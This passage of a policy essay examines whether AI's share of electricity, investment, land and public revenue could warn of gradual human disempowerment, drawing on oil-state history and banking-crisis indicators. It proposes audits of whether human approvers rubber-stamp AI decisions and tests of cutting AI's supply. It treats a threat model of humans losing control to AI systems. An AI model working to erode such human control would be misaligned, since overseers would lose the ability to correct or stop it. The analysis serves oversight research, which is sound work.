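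AI companies probably still provide only a small share of public revenue at the national level. If they paid a tenth of all corporate taxes, they would provide about 1% of public revenue in the average OECD country. But a national figure can obscure local dependence. Some Virginia counties get much of their tax revenue from data centres.

The share of government revenue that comes from AI would be hard to calculate. If a bank replaced its clerks with AI, it would pay less in payroll taxes and perhaps more in taxes on its profits, but its tax return would not show how much of the profit came from AI. The share that comes from taxes on wages would be easier to measure.

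The share of revenue that comes from taxes on wages would also reveal a problem that AI's share could miss. Irwin and colleagues warn that AI companies, like other multinationals, can avoid tax by moving profits to low-tax countries. Suppose a government collects $60 of every $100 from taxes on wages. If AI halves that $60 and the AI companies record their profits abroad, revenue falls to $70 and AI's share of it stays close to zero. The share from wages falls from 60% to 43%, which shows that the government depends less on people's work than before.

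### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Ross cites a common definition of a rentier state as one that receives rent from foreigners, collects it directly, and needs few of its people to produce it. AI fits this definition only partly. American AI companies sell many of their services to American businesses and consumers, so the government that taxes them still depends on an economy that involves many people. Private companies own the AI and can move some of their business abroad, whereas an oil field can't be moved.

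In these respects, AI today is more like the oil industry before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept much of the profit. Andersen and Ross find no strong evidence that oil income harmed democracy in that period. This is only partly reassuring, because if AI companies kept most of the profits, they could gain power at the expense of both governments and citizens, and a country's democracy score might not reflect it.

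Oil states have also always depended on their people to some extent. Iran's last shah spent much of the country's oil income on the military. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut exports to almost nothing, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, which ended the old government. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. A government whose AI systems ran its industries, police and weapons would not face strikes or mutinies. No country in the oil studies had such a government, so their experience could greatly understate the danger from AI.

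## Whether the shares could give early warning

An early-warning indicator has to move before a harmful event, reliably and early enough for people to act. Economists have tested such indicators especially thoroughly on banking crises, which are rare but have happened often enough to check the warnings against the record.

### How economists test a warning indicator

The standard indicator for banking crises is the credit-to-GDP gap. Economists add up what households and non-financial companies owe, divide the total by GDP, and subtract the ratio's long-run trend. If debts are 160% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 10 percentage points. The trend for each date uses only earlier data, because officials at the time could not have seen later figures.

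Drehmann (2013), in *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises*, tested the gap on 39 economies that had 33 crises in total. The warning is on whenever a country's gap exceeds a chosen threshold. It is correct if a crisis begins within three years, and otherwise it is a false alarm. The noise-to-signal ratio is the false alarm rate divided by the share of crises caught, so a lower ratio is better.

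| Threshold (percentage points) | Crises caught | Noise-to-signal ratio | Quiet periods with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 48% | 44% |
| 6 | 82% | 33% | 27% |
| 10 | 70% | 22% | 15% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more crises. The best choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which nobody knows precisely. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, 2018) therefore uses the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among those that catch at least two thirds of crises. That threshold is 9 points, and it caught 80% of the 30 crises in the data.

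An indicator can catch 80% of crises without a crisis being 80% likely after a warning. Aldasoro and colleagues put that likelihood at around 50%. For example, if 200 of 1,000 periods come shortly before a crisis, an indicator that catches 80% of them and gives a false alarm in 20% of the quiet periods will give 160 correct warnings and 160 false ones. Warnings are less reliable when crises are rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 periods came before a crisis, the same indicator would give 8 correct warnings and 198 false ones, so only 4% of its warnings would be right.

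The credit gap often crosses the threshold five to seven years before a crisis, and the test counts these early warnings as false alarms. In June 2017 the gap was above 9 points in Canada, China and Hong Kong, but none of them had a systemic banking crisis in the next three years. Property prices give a useful warning about two years before a crisis but are uninformative in the final year, because their growth has already slowed.

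Combining indicators can make warnings more reliable. Household debt payments, measured against their long-run average share of income, signal 68% of crises with a noise-to-signal ratio of 19%. If a warning also requires property prices to have been unusually high in the previous three years, the ratio falls to 12% and the combined indicator still signals over two thirds of crises.

The results depend on what goes into the measure. When Drehmann counted only bank loans, a threshold of 10 caught 48% of crises instead of 70%. In Britain, the narrower measure missed the build-up before the 2007 crisis because much of the new lending came from outside the banks. The results also depend on the choice of trend. *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap* (Kauko and Tölö, 2019) used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that the best trend adjusts much faster than the standard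 one.

### No past cases to learn from

Anyone could calculate a similar gap for AI's share of investment or electricity, but nobody could justify a warning threshold for it, because no country has ever lost control of its economy to machines. Without past cases, nobody can test whether a threshold of 5%, 15% or 50% would have given warning, or how early. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that disempowerment has no external reference point and leave open where the critical thresholds are.

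Banking crises also have fairly clear dates, while gradual disempowerment may not. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they have given up authority, and calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. Without one, researchers could disagree, even afterward, about whether disempowerment had happened.

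Duvenaud described a way to test forecasts of social change in the interview with 80,000 Hours. He and several others, including Alec Radford, who helped create GPT, are trying to train a language model only on text written before about 1930. They would ask it to predict newspaper headlines from 1940, improve their method until it worked well on the past, and then use it with a modern model to predict the 2030s. Keeping later text out of the training data is hard. The questions can also give away the answers, since asking whether Lithuania will invade Canada suggests that it might. The project could show which kinds of forecast to trust, but it can't test a warning of an event that has no precedent.

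Researchers could already test parts of the argument. They could check whether, in American states and European countries, data centres' share of electricity rises quickly before household bills go up or before governments lose the power to refuse new projects. A threshold from such a study would give warning of those smaller harms, but only indirectly of a general loss of control.

### Nordhaus's six tests

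Without past cases, economists can still look for the changes that theory predicts. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final journal version 2021), Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as a point beyond which improving computers make growth accelerate sharply. In practice, he dates it to when growth exceeds 20% a year.

The theory depends on how easily computers can replace labour. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to workers. If firms respond by using more than 10% more computing per worker, computing's share of their costs rises. Computers can also help make more computers, so this part of the economy can add to its own growth.

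Nordhaus simulated an economy in which capital becomes 10% more productive every year and replaces labour fairly easily. Growth explodes after about 70 years, and capital's share of income approaches 100%. Wages also grow faster and faster, reaching 200% a year by year 80, because labour receives a shrinking share of an enormous total. In Korinek and Suh's fast-automation simulations, by contrast, wages collapse. Workers could therefore be either rich or poor when labour's share is falling.

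| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's finding for the United States |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No, the ratio had fallen slowly |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Yes, but slowly |
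| Official statistics miss large productivity gains | No sign of this in other industries |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends into the future and concluded that "the Singularity is not near". In the simulation, growth takes off when capital's share of income reaches 80%. If the trend continued, that would happen in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information technology's share of capital would take more than a century to reach 80%.

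The conclusion was reasonable for the data, which end around 2015, but the dates are weak forecasts because they assume steady change in a process that would accelerate if the theory were right.

Nordhaus expected labour's decline to "flash warning signals" early enough for people to plan for a world without work. He pointed out that capital income would still reach people as long as they owned the companies. But workers without capital might still be unable to act on the warning, since they might lose bargaining power as their share of income fell.

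None of the six tests concerns energy or land. Nordhaus thought efficiency could overcome physical limits, and estimated that the energy needed per calculation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the 1940s. If that decline continued, computers could take over much of the economy without using a large share of its electricity.

### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) presents the Transformation Tracker, a monthly update of this approach with 12 US indicators. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital. It dropped two others because the data are hard to get or interpret, and a third, the ratio of capital to output, because the expected direction was unclear. Nordhaus expected it to rise, while the lab thinks it might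 rise at first but would eventually fall as each machine produced more.

Experts also disagree about whether real interest rates would rise or fall, which makes them of little use as a warning indicator. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab counts rising rates as a sign of transformation, because machines would earn more and people who expected to be rich would save less. Nordhaus wrote that rates would fall to zero as superintelligent capital became abundant.

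For each indicator, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab works out what range of values would be normal, as follows.

1. Researchers fit a straight-line trend to data from before 2020, typically starting in 1997. They also estimate how long deviations from the trend tend to last.
2. A computer generates many artificial histories with the same properties, and fits a new trend to each. This allows for uncertainty about the true trend.
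3. The computer simulates the years after 2019, but centres each simulation on the trend's value in 2010 instead of letting the trend continue.
4. Researchers compare the indicator's latest one-year average with the simulated averages.

A value at or above the 95th percentile, meaning at least as high as 95% of the simulations, is "strong" evidence of transformation. A value from the 80th percentile up to the 95th is "mild" evidence, one between the 20th and 80th is "neutral", and one at or below the 20th is "contradictory". The newest readings are from 1 July 2026.

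| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output; two measures of productivity growth; growth in primary energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

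None of the indicators was contradictory. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists two strong, three mild and seven with no evidence for May, so July had one more mild reading than May. The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation in either month.

### What "strong evidence" means

Holding the trend flat after 2010 can make a share look abnormal when it is only continuing its earlier trend. Suppose a share rises by 0.3 percentage points a year both before and after 2010, and typically fluctuates by about one point around its trend. By 2026 it would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level, far outside the normal range. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab held the trend flat deliberately, because it counts a persistent trend as evidence and wants indicators that were falling to recover before they count. This makes sense for judging how far the economy has moved towards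 automation, but it is less suitable for an alarm, which should react to something new.

The "strong" reading for capital's share of income, for example, is weak evidence that AI has taken income from workers. The tracker's note describes a long upward trend that has continued, and Nordhaus found much of the same rise before modern AI existed. The measure is also imprecise. Nordhaus counted all income except employees' pay, so his figure included depreciation, mineral royalties and some of what self-employed people earn from their own work. Housing may also account for part of the increase.

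With no real change, an average of about 2.4 of the 12 indicators would be at or above the 80th percentile by chance. In July, six were. Six or more would be that high only about 2% of the time if the indicators were independent, but several measure closely related things, such as software's share of different kinds of capital. Old trends and this overlap could explain much of the excess.

The percentiles also measure how unusual a value is, not how dangerous. The 9-point threshold for the credit gap comes from a record of actual crises, whereas the 95th percentile is a statistical convention.

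The tracker's energy indicators measure growth in total use rather than AI's share. If data centres took electricity from factories while the total stayed the same, AI's share would rise but the electricity indicator would not. The indicator could also rise because people bought electric cars. Electricity is only part of primary energy, so electricity generation can grow faster while growth in primary energy stays near its average, as happened here.

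The supply-chain indicators are more relevant to human control. They show how much of the money spent on a product ends up with owners of capital rather than workers, including at suppliers. Suppose a company sells a server for $1,000, pays $200 in wages, keeps $300 for its owners and spends $500 on parts. If the parts supplier pays $200 in wages and keeps $300, capital receives $600, or 60% of the price. At 100%, machines would be making machines without human labour. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that this share is flat or slightly falling for electronics. This is mildly reassuring, because in Korinek's models people are protected as long as machines depend on their labour.

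The tracker as a whole tests for explosive growth, meaning growth that capital can drive without more workers. Such growth could happen while people owned the machines, lived well and voted on what to build. People could also lose control in an economy growing at 2% a year, if officials and managers stopped making real decisions. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab described the indicators in an earlier version of the tracker as consistent with AI-driven explosive growth but not necessarily proof of it.

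The tracker is not designed to give early warning either, because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators. Those measures make false alarms less likely, but a transformation would already be under way by the time output growth was clearly abnormal.

### Using AI and losing control to it

Measures of AI adoption would react sooner, but they raise another problem. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, objects that many proposed measures don't separate uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. If programmers let AI write all their code, the adoption rate is 100% whether they have lost control of their work or are building things they could never have built before.

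The post suggests adding interviews, asking people whether they feel disempowered, and checking whether they can predict what a system will do. It also suggests testing whether human overseers merely rubber-stamp AI decisions by sending them some that they ought to reject. One reader replied that this test would miss other failures, such as an organisation that spots a problem but responds slowly or avoids acting because it fears liability.

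Payroll data give some support for distinguishing between kinds of AI use. Stanford Digital Economy Lab researchers studied 25,000 American firms and found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2% a year in the least exposed. Employment was weaker in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but showed no clear relationship with how often people work alongside it. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the sample, and across all ages, employment grew even in the most exposed occupations.

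The cause is disputed. The researchers cite Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found similar age patterns in Denmark but no link to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. They also cite Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who think remote work explains the fall in junior hiring. Even if AI is the cause, losing a job is different from losing control of the economy.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Deger Turan was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Turan co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and runs the forecasting platform Metaculus. Duvenaud considers such an index very hard to build, because it requires defining what a group of people wants and what would have happened if they had wanted something else. In July 2026, Metaculus listed indexes on the spread of AI, readiness for artificial general intelligence and threats to American democracy, but none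 on gradual disempowerment. A small website, *Tracking AI Influence*, collects indicators and news on the subject.

Better data would help any such index. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) combines figures on AI investment, adoption, industrial robots and data centres' electricity use. Gondauri and Batiashvili acknowledge that there are no comparable worldwide data yet on which tasks firms delegate to AI or how often people override it. Those data would measure human control more directly than the figures they were able to collect.

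### When people start aiming at the measure

An indicator can stop working once people have a reason to influence it. Suppose a government stopped approving data centres once they used 15% of the electricity that utilities sold. Companies could build their own gas plants, which utility sales would not include, or move their computing across the border. The official share would stay below 15% while AI's real use of energy kept rising.

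International banking rules already use the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide to how much capital banks should hold. Drehmann notes that the rules recommend counting all credit, partly because a measure limited to bank loans could encourage banks to move lending elsewhere.

Measures of control are just as easy to game. If a law required a person to approve every large AI purchase, a company could satisfy it by having one employee click "approve" 500 times a day. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns against training AI to maximise a formal measure of human power. Someone given a remote control for the universe without being told what the buttons do would score highly on such a measure but still be helpless.

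If officials respond to a warning and prevent the harm, the warning looks just like a false alarm in the data. Anyone keeping a record would need to note what people did after each warning, as well as whether the harm occurred.

### Pairing resource shares with evidence on control

A single share isn't enough to tell a useful industry from a loss of control, but it may help when combined with other evidence. The panel below draws on evidence about data centres, past booms, farmland and oil states. It is new, and nobody has tested it.

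| Resource share | Evidence on control | A worrying combination |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of investment | Who owns AI companies and gets the profits; who approves the spending | The share rises, profits go to few people or straight back into AI, and nobody rejects any projects |
| AI's share of electricity | Household energy costs relative to income; tests of cutting AI's supply | The share rises, households use less because of the cost, and a test cut fails |
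| AI's share of a river basin's water in the driest month | Household water costs; who has to cut back first | Homes and farms face limits while data centres don't |
| AI's share of industrial land with a grid connection | Who owns the land; rents and food prices; planning refusals | A few companies own most of it and councils can no longer refuse them |
| All of these | Household consumption and labour's share of income | Both shares fall and most households consume no more than before |

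The panel should include ownership because, in Korinek's models, it determines who gains from machines. A useful figure would be the share of AI profits that reaches ordinary households through pension funds, dividends and taxes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI could concentrate economic power among a few people without disempowering humanity as a whole, so the panel should record how widely ownership is spread and whether the owners are human. It could also include AI's share of public revenue, which affects whether governments still depend on their citizens' work.

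To find out who approves spending, auditors could sample large projects and check who proposed each one, who could have refused it and how often those people refuse projects. They could also submit a few deliberately bad proposals without telling the approvers. These checks would show more than an organisation chart, which might list a human manager who never disagrees with the AI system.

Household consumption as a share of GDP shows whether the economy still serves people, and labour's share of income shows whether it still needs their work. Both should be reported alongside actual amounts, since households can consume more even as their share of a fast-growing GDP falls. Averages can also hide losses among poorer households, so the panel should show what those households consume.

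The prices of necessities help to detect absolute disempowerment. The best measure is the share of income that poorer households spend on food, housing, energy and water. As with land prices, researchers would need to compare places with many data centres to similar places with few.

A tested ability to cut supply is the most direct evidence of control, and the hardest to get. Grid operators may have contracts that let them disconnect a data centre, but a contract doesn't show what would happen if they disconnected it. A test would cut AI computing substantially for several days, with backup generators off, and check whether hospitals, payments and food deliveries kept working. It would have to start small and be well prepared. If officials refused ever to run one because too much depended on AI, their refusal would be evidence of lost control.

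### Two countries with the same share

Arlia and Borvia are invented countries with stable populations. Each uses 200 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, of which AI uses 30, or 15%. Five years ago, AI's share was 5% in both.

| | Arlia | Borvia |
|---|---|---|
| Total electricity use, five years ago and now | 150 → 200 TWh | 200 → 200 TWh |
| Electricity for everything except AI | 142.5 → 170 TWh | 190 → 170 TWh |
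| GDP growth over five years | 20% | 30% |
| Household consumption, share of GDP | 62% → 62% | 62% → 48% |
| Labour's share of income | 58% → 50% | 58% → 44% |
| AI profits reaching ordinary households | 70% | 8% |
| Large AI projects rejected | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Necessities, share of poorer households' income | 55% → 50% | 55% → 68% |
| Test cut of AI's supply | Essential services kept working | Stopped after three hours when payments failed |

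In Arlia, new power plants supplied the electricity for AI's growth, and other users have 19% more than before. Labour's share of income fell, which would look alarming by itself, but households receive most of the AI profits and consume 20% more. Officials still reject some projects, and they know the country can manage with much less AI for a while.

In Borvia, other users have lost 11% of their electricity. Household consumption has grown by less than 1% in five years, although GDP has grown by 30%. Poorer households spend much more of their income on necessities. Nobody rejects AI projects, and nobody can safely switch the systems off. A forecaster who looked only at GDP would prefer Borvia, and one who looked only at AI's share of electricity would see no difference.

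Real cases would rarely be this clear. A country might have cheap food and widely held company shares but no ability to cut the supply of resources to AI, and there is no objective way to weigh these against each other. Combining the measures into one score would hide such conflicts, so it is better to publish them separately.

### When to open an inquiry

A government could open an inquiry when AI's share of a resource has risen for two years in a row and at least two kinds of evidence on control have worsened over the same period. Requiring two years of growth would rule out many brief fluctuations. Requiring more than one kind of evidence could reduce false alarms, as adding property prices to household debt did for warnings of banking crises. Household consumption and labour's share should count as one kind, since wages pay for much of what households buy. This rule would lead to an inquiry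 in Borvia but not in Arlia.

A failed supply test should be enough on its own to justify a warning, even if AI's share of electricity is small and steady. The same applies if auditors find that the people who approve AI spending accept nearly every bad proposal.

An inquiry would have to establish whether AI caused the changes, who gained from them, and which decisions people could still reverse. An inquiry costs little compared with the harm it might prevent, so frequent false alarms are acceptable as grounds for starting one. Limits on data centres cost more, so they need stronger evidence. Aldasoro and colleagues similarly use two thresholds for the credit gap. The amber threshold, at 4 points, was chosen to catch at least 90% of crises, and the red threshold is 9 points.

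The two-year rule and the number of worsening measures are judgements, and no data exist to set them better. Governments should therefore publish the rule before they see the readings. Otherwise, officials who depend on AI companies for revenue could find a reason to dismiss each warning.
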